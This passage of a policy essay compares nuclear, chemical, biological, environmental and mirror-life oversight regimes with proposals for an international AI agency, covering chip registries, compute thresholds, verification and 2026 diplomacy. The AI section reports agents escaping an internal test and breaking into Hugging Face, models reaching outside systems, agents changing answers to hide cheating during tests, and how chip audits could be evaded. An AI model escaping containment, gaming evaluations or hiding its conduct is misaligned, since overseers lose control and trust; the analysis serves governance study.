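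Scientists have since discussed limits at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester, and some research funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating a mirror organism. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. None of this is a binding international ban. The Biological Weapons Convention would forbid making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it defines weapons by their purpose, so a laboratory making them out of curiosity would not violate it. National biosafety regulators would decide whether to authorise the work, and some countries have no specific rule for it.

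Building a mirror organism would take a large team many years, so colleagues, funders or suppliers would probably notice an attempt before any government did. That protection will weaken if the work becomes cheaper, and, like other biological research, the work is difficult to verify.

Researchers and companies have given up very little by not creating mirror organisms. No company sells them, and researchers can still develop single mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Deciding where to stop is difficult because some research on these molecules could also bring a whole organism closer. Stopping too early could block useful medicines, but if the limit is set too late, anyone willing to ignore it would have only a few steps left to create a mirror organism.

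Mirror life is an unusual case for Rabitz's theory. The uncertainty is great, but no country has the technology, so none has an advantage to protect. The United States and the Soviet Union were in a similar position before either had an atomic bomb, but secrecy prevented them from negotiating. Scientists warned publicly about mirror life when the only thing to give up was a line of research.

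## Proposals for an international body to oversee advanced AI

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is already a huge industry, whereas nobody makes money from mirror organisms. Anyone who wants to restrict frontier AI has to deal with companies, investors and governments committed to it. No international body can inspect those companies or limit what they build. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a discussion forum on AI, and in the autumn of 2026 governments argued over whether to add something stronger.

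### Slow erosion and sudden loss

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with a slow build-up of smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. In the slow scenario, society could tolerate any one of these harms, but together they weaken institutions until society collapses under a shock it could otherwise have survived. Other researchers describe a gradual loss of control without any attack. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until people no longer know enough to take those decisions back.

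In this argument, small harms accumulate until they cross a threshold, but nobody has found a unit for measuring the accumulated damage. The closest available data is a count of reported incidents, which rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The count relies on news coverage, so it partly reflects journalists' interest, and it measures new incidents each year rather than accumulated damage. Whether small harms ever add up to a dangerous level depends on how fast damaged institutions recover, and no one has a good estimate of that rate.

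Advanced AI raises two concerns about irreversibility. The first is the release of a model's weights, the file of numbers that essentially makes up a trained model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy and run the model, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot withdraw the model or repair the copies. The second concern is a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer stop an AI system that resists shutdown or designs its own successors.

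In July 2026, several of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its own models had reached real outside systems during similar tests. These incidents prove that developers can lose control of AI systems, but they are weaker evidence that the loss could be permanent.

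Critics dispute both kinds of risk. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt and correct mistakes. They would rather make society resilient than restrict who has the technology. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, drew a similar conclusion from the attack on his company. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports his view that the biggest risk is an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended more open-source tools and warned against letting science-fiction imagery guide decisions.

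The two sides of the debate over published weights are probably thinking of different dangers. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous once defenders have used it to fix them, but one that helps someone make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer because people can't be made immune quickly.

### Five designs and their models

Academic lawyers proposed an international AI organisation as early as 2018. The idea became prominent in mid-2023, when companies, the UN secretary-general and the Pope called for an "IAEA for AI". Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the proposals that year in *International AI Institutions*. The main designs still under discussion all fit models they described.

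| Design | Copied from | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | The IPCC | Assess the evidence for all governments | It cannot make rules |
| Standards and certification | ICAO, the Financial Action Task Force | Certify that a country regulates its own developers properly | Members have to penalise the others |
| Inspectorate | The IAEA | Check companies and data centres directly | It needs each state's consent |
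| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Build the most advanced systems itself | Outsiders may see a monopoly |
| Treaty limiting development | The Non-Proliferation Treaty | Forbid training above a set limit | Every capable state has to join |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives one of the fullest accounts of an inspectorate. Belfield's International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and help poorer countries benefit from AI, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology. He expects it to grow in steps. National AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on methods, and governments would turn those methods into standards at summits. The agency would then check whether companies do what they have promised, and only later audit data centres.

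To give countries a reason to accept this, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would sell the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. Many steps in making these chips each depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or in places friendly to it. The chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country could not stockpile them and then leave. This incentive resembles the trade limits in the chemical weapons ban but could be much stronger.

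Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and without China. That would make it easier to found but considerably less useful, since it would leave out DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers. He responds to the charge that this is hostile to China by arguing that American export controls already deny China the best chips, while his agreement would offer a way to regain access.

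He also describes a joint laboratory where the United States, its allies and companies would carry out the largest training runs under tight security. CERN is an imperfect model because it publishes its results and has no monopoly on physics. A laboratory that replaced private development would be closer to the Authority proposed in 1946, and if the United States led it, China would have much the same reason to refuse as Stalin had.

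The most restrictive design is a treaty that caps AI training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets out a "pause button" for compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models. One of its eleven mechanisms is a chip that stops working unless an authority renews its licence. Others would limit how many chips an owner can connect, track each chip from the factory, or set production quotas. The paper, which has a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI, acknowledges that much of the hardware is not ready and that the political will may not exist.

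The companies have also moved closer to supporting regulation. In the five weeks before mid-July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published detailed views on the subject. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls their prescriptions "remarkably similar". Fortune (2026) reported that later that month, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools that could "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

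### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have the most to examine if frontier training continued to need enormous amounts of hardware, and nobody could hide a site on the scale Belfield projected. He estimated in 2024 that a single training run in 2030 might need the equivalent of tens of millions of H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people.

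Chips are the easiest part to count. Each could have a unique number, and sellers could record every transfer in a registry. Belfield says the registry could start with reports from six companies. Auditors would visit data centres and check a random sample of chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 registered chips and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 of them. A sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one missing chip. If the owner had moved only 100, the chance would be 26 percent, so someone trying to avoid detection would gradually take a few chips from each of many sites. The IAEA has the same difficulty detecting plutonium that disappears a little at a time.

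An auditor could also test where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A late reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is farther away, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

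Satellites can find large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but cannot show what the chips inside are computing. The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer users' questions. The consultants of 1946 raised a similar problem with atomic plants.

Checking a training run would therefore require evidence about the computation itself. Owners could report how they use their chips, and auditors could send challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job might answer too late. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed a more thorough method, in which a developer saves copies of the model at intervals and an inspector repeats short stretches of the training to check whether each leads from one copy to the next. This could confirm that a declared run went as described, but it would not find a run on undeclared chips.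 Nuclear inspectors in Iraq failed because declarations there were incomplete.

Model tests come closest to what governments want to know, such as whether a system helps a novice make a pathogen or can break into a protected network. A bad result is strong evidence of danger, but a good result may only mean that the testers failed to draw out an ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. A model can also distort the result by changing its behavior during a test, which plutonium cannot do during an inspection. Stanciuc reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told the Security Council that agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating.

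| | Nuclear material | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Chips, and the hours they run |
| The amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium, the same every year | The operations needed for a given ability, which fall as methods improve |
| Sign of a theft | Material is missing | Possibly none, since a copied model leaves the original in place |
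| Sign of a secret plant | Traces of uranium or plutonium | No such traces, but large sites use a lot of power |

The most serious difference is that a model can be copied. Material accounting works because removing material from a plant creates a shortfall in the records. Copying a model's weights removes nothing, so the chip records could be completely accurate while a criminal group was running a stolen model. Counting chips can help control what developers make, but protecting the finished model requires computer security. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

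### A threshold that keeps moving

Regulators have used compute to decide which models to examine because a developer knows how much training will require before it begins, when nobody can yet test the model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act sets it at 10^25.

Any such compute threshold becomes less effective as better training methods reduce the compute a developer needs for a given ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect these improvements to make every fixed threshold obsolete before long. A developer could then match the models that worried the regulator while staying below the threshold, and a regulator that looked only at compute would miss the new model.

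If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If better methods cut the operations needed for the same ability to a third each year, a developer will need about 11,000 chips after one year, 3,600 after two and 1,200 after three. A comparable change for nuclear inspectors would be the plutonium needed for a bomb falling from 8 kg to 300 g during negotiations over access.

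Limits on the size of a computing cluster have a related weakness, because a smaller cluster can do the same training by running for longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite regulatory proposals that set the limits at 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in 28 hours, and one a tenth as fast would need less than 12 days.

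The paper suggests that experts lower the limit on compute whenever a new model uses less of it to match an older one on a broad set of tests. That would work for a while, but each reduction would affect more companies and universities, until the necessary hardware was too common to track.

An agency could use developers' total stocks of chips to choose which companies to watch. These may be a better guide than the size of any single training run, since researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. The agency could then test the companies' models, but this would require much deeper access, including to models used only internally. Belfield acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements would make his proposals much less compelling. Such improvements would weaken the chip registry less than the fixed threshold.

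### Where governments stand

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Like the IPCC, the panel assesses evidence and cannot impose rules.

More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked in September 2025 for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Governments have not agreed on any binding red lines.

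A year later, a group of leaders and ministers went further than the UN had. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory tests before a model's release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and for shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. By 22 September, leaders or ministers from the European Commission and 21 countries had signed, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Because the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), the signatories lacked authority over most of the companies that concerned them.

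The Security Council met the next day, in its first session devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked for better reporting of AI incidents, according to Xinhua. Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems for verifying that states kept their promises. Altman wanted common ways to measure capabilities, and Delangue wanted companies to share full records of what their agents had done. Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start, but the World Health Organization's experience with outbreaks suggests that reports will be late and incomplete if those who report first suffer most for it.

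On 9 November nine states and nine companies signed a further text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). The signatories included Britain, France and Japan, which had not joined the September call when it was published, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and Chinese companies did not sign. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These may prove more useful than they sound, since it took a defector to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

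The Paris text is weaker on institutions than the September call. Its signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing information about incidents would help. American companies can sign such a text without their government, but this does not give foreign inspectors the right to enter an American data centre.

The United States opposes new global structures to oversee AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his country totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. However, Axios reports that the US government itself intervened twice in the early summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier models, so it seems to object mainly to anyone else making such decisions.

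China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has promised to consult other countries on the basis of openness and open-source cooperation, according to China Daily (2026). In November 2026 he told the Security Council that states should not erect "technological barriers" or overstretch the idea of national security (Xinhua, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). The obvious target is export controls on chips, which Belfield would use to make countries comply, so China's support for a UN body does not mean it would support an inspectorate enforced that way.

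UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not specify who would provide the oversight.

Britain hopes to make progress through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact with four guardrails. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists them as human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. No other government has to accept the compact. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 includes both the United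 States and China, an advantage over the September and November groups, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs both countries' support.

### Objections to a nuclear-style agency

Many researchers think the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is misleading. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on it and found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits. AI has uses throughout the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology. Private companies lead its development, and software changes faster than treaties do. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the effects of an atomic bomb were clear after Hiroshima.

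Belfield answers that governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new generation will provide evidence about the rest. This is plausible for misuse, where testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker. It is less convincing for a gradual loss of control, which no single test would reveal. Hatz defends the analogy more modestly, arguing that a comparison can be useful because two technologies differ. For example, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid proposals that lock in one country's lead.

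The objection that software spreads is harder to answer. Belfield points out that although a finished model is only a file, training it requires large, expensive machines, so an agency could intervene before the file exists. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz discusses, also thinks verification could become manageable if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods early. But advocates of chip controls admit that nothing in nuclear technology is really comparable to the release of a trained model. Controls on training can delay the spread of an ability but cannot reverse it, and the delay shortens as the compute needed for that ability falls.

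Some critics expect several overlapping bodies instead of one agency, an arrangement scholars call a regime complex. The diplomacy of 2026 supports this forecast, since the UN panel, the network of national testing institutes, the Paris signatories and the G20 already cover some of the same issues. Supporters of this arrangement can cite aviation, where ICAO and the American regulator share the work. It is also easier to start, because a government can join one body and refuse another. However, the bodies could all end up collecting reports without any of them having the right to enter a data centre.

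An agency could also entrench the companies it regulates. Large developers can afford audits and licences more easily than small ones, and a limit on chips would favour countries that already have them. Delangue warns about this kind of asymmetry, which could cause the same resentment that many states feel towards the five recognised nuclear powers. In response, Belfield proposes applying the rules only to the very largest training runs and sharing the benefits of AI. Restricting the rules to those runs becomes difficult if capable models need less and less compute.

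States might rely on threats instead of an agency. One proposal in Hatz's review, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts nuclear deterrence to AI. Each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any project of its own that seemed about to give it control of superintelligence. States could do this without a treaty, but they would need good intelligence about what rivals were building, and a mistaken attack on a data centre could start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent.

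A government that accepted all of Belfield's replies would still have to worry about how long an AI agency would take to develop comprehensive inspections. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but had no model agreement for inspecting all of a country's nuclear material until the early 1970s. At the same pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would reach that stage in about 2041.

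## What separates the bodies that work from those that fail

The oversight bodies in the ten cases differ in what they can count, whom they can send to inspect, and what they can do about a breach.

| Case | What it counts | Who may inspect | Voting rule | Penalty | From breach to detection | Is the harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 atomic plan | Uranium and dangerous plants | The Authority, which would own the plants | No veto on punishment (Baruch) | Fixed in advance | Never tested | Weapons yes, knowledge no |
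| Nuclear material | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | The IAEA, with the state's consent | Majority on the board, veto in the Security Council | UN sanctions, if the Council agrees | Usually years; in North Korea, months after inspections began | Partly; South Africa disarmed |
| Chemical weapons | Tonnes of declared agents | The OPCW | Two-thirds, no veto | Loss of voting rights | About 12 years for Syria's hidden bombs | Stocks yes, deaths no |
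| Biological weapons | Nothing | Nobody | Consensus in practice | None without the Security Council | 14 years for the Soviet programme | No, once a disease spreads |
| Disease outbreaks | Reported cases | Nobody, apart from the two smallpox laboratories | The director-general declares emergencies | None | Three months of concealment for SARS; a day for the first COVID-19 alert | Only while an outbreak is small |
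| Ozone layer | Tonnes made and traded | Nobody, but anyone can measure the air | Two-thirds, with majorities of rich and developing countries | Loss of treaty rights, including trade | About five years for CFC-11 | Yes, over decades |
| Carbon dioxide | Tonnes emitted | Experts review reports | Consensus | None | No binding limit to breach | Only by removing the gas from the air |
| Orbital debris | Tracked objects | Anyone with radar | Consensus | Fines under national licences | Short for most satellites | In low orbits within years, in high ones hardly |
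| Technologies not yet in use | Nothing routinely | National regulators | Usually consensus | National law only | Three months for the 2012 iron release | Probably not for gene drives or mirror life |
| Advanced AI | Chips and operations, in proposals | Nobody yet | None yet | None yet | No binding global rule to breach | Not once others have copied a model |

Stronger inspection rights did not reliably mean that breaches were noticed sooner. The OPCW has the strongest inspection rights of any existing body in the table, yet Syria's bombs stayed hidden for about 12 years. Delays were shorter where outsiders could collect evidence without permission, as with satellites and CFC-11, or where people could speak freely, as with the iron release. The longest delays occurred in closed states that worked secretly indoors. Defectors, exiles and scientists with no role in the treaty made many of the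 discoveries.

The response to a detected breach depended more on votes and leverage. Even a proven breach may have few consequences when one state can block a decision, as in the Security Council. OPCW members could outvote Syria's allies, but the penalty they imposed did Syria little harm. Only the ozone treaty combines a vote that no single state can block with a penalty that threatens an offender's trade, and it also pays poorer members to comply.

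Delays in detection matter more when harm spreads quickly. Five years of undetected emissions added little to the CFC-11 already in the air, but an infection or a gene drive could spread beyond control in much less time. A body that takes five years to notice a problem may therefore be adequate for a pollutant that builds up slowly, but too slow for anything that copies itself.

### What 224 evaluations found

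In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a lawyer and health researcher at York University in Canada, published a review of research on whether treaties work. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. About 82 of these had enough detail for their results to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

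Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, summarise the results for six fields. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Child labour, for example, tended to rise in countries that joined the UN's convention on children's rights and to fall in those that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

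The team also compared four design features in the five fields outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, did better than those without. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Wasil and colleagues, however, concluded from five security agreements that verification is essential. These findings seem to conflict, but both could hold if oversight helps mainly when it leads to consequences. Inspectors found North Korea's discrepancy quickly, but the Security Council did not act on it in time. Enforcement also depends on oversight, because states can hardly penalise a cheat they have not identified.

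The team planned its comparisons by field and by enforcement in advance, in a protocol called *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not choose them to suit the results. The protocol counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, but Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the review, described enforcement more narrowly to Nautilus, as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. The finding therefore probably applies more to formal penalties than to public shaming.

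Poirier and Hoffman explain that the team converted every result to a z-statistic to compare outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows. A z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, so it depends on both the size of the effect and the amount of data. The same effect measured on four times as many observations gives a z-statistic twice as large. Trade economists often have records for thousands of pairs of countries, while a researcher studying chemical disarmament has a handful of arsenals, so the method may make trade treaties look better by comparison. A few treaties can also work well even if the average is zero. And states may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are.

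The measured effects were also largest around the time of signing, much smaller after ratification and absent once a treaty took legal force. The team suggests that negotiation and publicity change behaviour more than law does, although governments may also sign treaties that require what they already planned to do. Treaties negotiated in small groups did better too, but a small group cannot control a stock to which every country adds, and its restrictions may push the activity elsewhere. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* cites research on forest protection in which broad international cooperation generally reduced such displacement.

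### Known and unknown thresholds

Unlike statistics on past treaties, experiments can show what would happen if scientists knew exactly where a danger line was, at least for students playing for money. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, played in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips for a common pool at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05, but if the group fell short of a threshold, normally 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

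The 2012 experiment had four treatments of ten groups each. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much the players knew about the threshold. In the uncertain treatments, a computerised wheel picked the threshold after everyone had paid, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
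|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm, but not knowing the threshold ruined cooperation. The arithmetic of one expensive chip explains why. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range w chips wide, an extra chip within that range cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1/w. To its buyer it is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros, and it costs €1. Buying it pays only if

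w ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8

With a range of 10 chips, the chip is worth €1.55 to the buyer. With a range of 20 it is worth €0.80, so a selfish player leaves someone else to buy it. With a range of 100 it is worth only €0.20 to the buyer, although €2 to the ten players together. The groups' behaviour changed between ranges of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. When everyone knows the threshold, the last chip saves its buyer the full €15, and in Barrett's theoretical work the catastrophe then serves as the penalty that enforces the agreement.

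Players with the widest range and a fixed loss proposed an average target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. The climate negotiations have similarly produced ambitious goals, weaker pledges and still weaker policies.

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) used a repeated game to test whether better science could help groups that started out uncertain. They had 240 people in Western Australia play ten rounds in groups of six. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent when the threshold was known to be $120 and 42 percent when it could be anything from $0 to $240. In two further treatments, players learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to $84–156 did not help, as the chance was 38 percent. Narrowing it to $108–132 raised the chance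 to 61 percent, but with ten groups per treatment the increase could have been luck. Contributions in the second half did rise significantly after the narrower warning.

The experiments support each other less than their number suggests. The 2012 and 2014 papers report identical results for the known threshold and the widest range, so they probably share those groups. Real states are also unequal, negotiate for years and can punish each other. But the mechanism does not depend on who is playing, and it fits carbon dioxide and orbital debris well. People chose the 1.5°C goal and the risk limit that ESA proposes for low orbit. A government that slightly exceeds either one has no reason to expect a sudden loss, so announcing such a limit is unlikely to change much by itself.

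Negotiators did not know of a precise threshold for ozone either. Barrett and Dannenberg credit the ozone treaty's success to its trade restrictions, which made staying out costly for any country as long as most others joined. They also cite an agreement on oil tankers, whose technical standards became more attractive to each country as others adopted them. Both treaties gave countries a strong incentive to take part, which an uncertain threshold could not have done.

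### Unable, unwilling or asked for little

Whether a treaty needs penalties depends partly on why states break their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that governments tend to keep their agreements, because states negotiate treaties to suit their interests and officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to reconsider it each time. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes argue, the usual reasons are unclear obligations, a lack of money or skilled staff, and changes that take longer than planned. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Clearer rules and practical help are therefore usually better remedies, and some breaches are tolerable if overall compliance is acceptable.

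Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove their starting assumption. They ask how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high mainly because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They called the size of the required change the depth of cooperation. A deeper agreement gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. For example, if the cost of cutting a pollutant rises with the square of the cut, a state that must cut by 40 percent saves 400 times as much by cheating as one that must cut by 2 percent. Perfect compliance with the 2 percent treaty would be no evidence that the 40 percent treaty could survive without penalties.

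The cases support both sides. Russia was late to stop producing CFCs, and the United States and Russia were late to destroy their chemical weapons, because they lacked the capacity to meet their deadlines. Money and patience worked better in these cases than punishment would have. The Soviet biological programme and Syria's hidden stocks were deliberate violations, which technical help would not have ended. The Paris Agreement fits the argument of Downs and his colleagues, because a country that sets its own target can comply without changing its policies.

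The ozone treaty is the hardest case for a simple version of either view, because it required deep cuts and achieved high compliance mostly through help, but with trade penalties in reserve. Poirier and Hoffman's finding on enforcement supports the view of Downs and his colleagues, although trade treaties worked with or without formal penalties. This is probably because a country that breaks a trade deal can expect its partners to withdraw their own concessions. A country that responds to a polluter by abandoning its own pollution cuts also harms itself.

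### How much an inspector may see

Penalizing or helping a state requires knowing what it has done, and some states will not let others find out. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why rivals seldom agree to limits that would save both of them money. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting inspectors look anywhere, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than comply.

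In a much simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state gains 30 if it arms in secret and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, p, satisfies 20p ≥ 30(1 − p), which means at least 60 percent. If the state can safely allow inspectors only enough access for a 40 percent chance of detection, no agreement is possible. If secret arming would gain it only 10, the required chance falls to 33 percent and an agreement becomes possible. For this reason, they expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a total ban, under which a few hidden bombs would matter far more.

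The historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could monitor, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspectors. A government with something to hide can also cite security as a pretext, so the theory is more convincing where internal documents show what leaders feared.

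Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the problem is worse for some dual-use technologies than for others. One factor is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. Another is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, because inspectors of something common will see many unrelated secrets. They sorted 29 episodes from the history of weapons technology:

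| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | 16 episodes, including warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology: agreement possible, often with intrusive inspection | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

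The best evidence for this theory comes from missiles and satellites. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed. Satellites meanwhile became harder to classify, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Hostility alone cannot explain the difference, because the same two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while their satellite talks were stalled.

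Both theories help explain the dispute over Iran. Enrichment plants are few, large and mostly separate from other military sites, so inspecting them normally reveals little about a country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why states accepted IAEA inspections at all. The technology has not changed since June 2025, but agreement has become harder to reach. Other states need more assurance because Iran's uranium is close to bomb grade, and Iran has more to fear from disclosure because its enemies have bombed its plants. Coe and Vaynman's argument explains this change better because it also covers what a rival might do with the information.

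The United States objected in 2001 that visits to check for biological weapons would miss cheats and expose secrets, which closely matches the theory. Vaynman and Volpe's classification is less convincing. They note that chemical and biological weapons both have narrow military roles and related civilian technologies throughout the economy, yet they place modern biotechnology in the worst group and chemistry in a better one. Chemical inspectors work in commercial plants under rules that protect company secrets. The difference may owe more to how easily germs can be regrown from a tiny sample than to how widely industry uses biology.

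Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the worst group, which would make controls on military AI unworkable. Their forecast applies to rules that permit civilian systems and restrict military ones. A cap on all very large training runs would not require inspectors to tell the two apart, much as the 1946 plan would have treated any mine outside the Authority as a violation, whatever its purpose. But inspectors would still enter data centres full of commercial and military secrets, and the cap would also stop useful civilian work. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead of what they possess, but concede that other states could then respond only after the damage was done.

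Politics matters as well as technology. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that a change of leader or unrest at home can make rivals more willing to sign agreements, sometimes with thorough inspections and sometimes with very light ones.

### Accumulating harm and single breaches

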